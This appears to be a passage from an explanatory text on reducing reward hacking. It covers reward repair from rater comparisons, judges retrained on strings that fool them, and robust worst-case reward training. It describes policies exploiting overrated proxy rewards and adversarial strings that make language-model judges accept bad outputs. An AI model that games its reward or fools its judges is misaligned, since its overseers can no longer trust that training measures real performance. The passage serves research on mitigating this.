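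*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reduces the risk of hidden outputs by having raters compare the current policy's behavior with that of a reference policy. In the last example, the reference policy produces A 30% of the time, so comparisons with B would show that the proxy underrates A. The method, preference-based reward repair, keeps the original proxy, adds a learned correction to it, and retains all earlier comparisons. Where the proxy agrees with the raters, a penalty holds the correction near zero. Where they disagree, the method favors lowering the reward of the rejected behavior over raising that of the preferred one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve overrated behavior. These penalties fade over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

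These comparisons can still miss the best behavior if neither policy shows it. A variant instead compares the two policies that differ most among those the data have not ruled out. For tasks with finitely many states and a true reward that is linear in known features, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this variant's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, so training cannot settle at a fixed point with a regret of 0.4.

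In a set of simulated tasks known for reward hacking, reward repair matched or beat every other method tested, and it needed substantially fewer preference comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so the experiments do not test biases that raters share.

One round of repair may not eliminate a language-model judge's false positives. Gupta and Joshi fine-tuned judges on short strings known to fool them. This cut the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted in 9–31% of cases.

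### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues' robust method needs no new labels. It trains the policy to maximize the lowest true reward consistent with a given correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy.

In the running example, only one reward besides the true one has the same mean and variance and fits the correlation equally well. It gives A, B and C about 0.89, 0.62 and 2.23. The policy that maximizes the lower of the expected rewards under these two answers A 95.2% of the time and C 4.8%, and its expected reward is 0.952 under both.

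In five simulated environments, the method achieved higher worst-case rewards than the χ² penalty from *Correlated Proxies*. It also had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a second version of the method finds the weights that would hurt the policy most.

The result depends on the correlation that the developers supply. A sample without C suggests a correlation of 1. If the developers use that value, the robust objective reduces to the proxy reward, and the best policy again always answers C.
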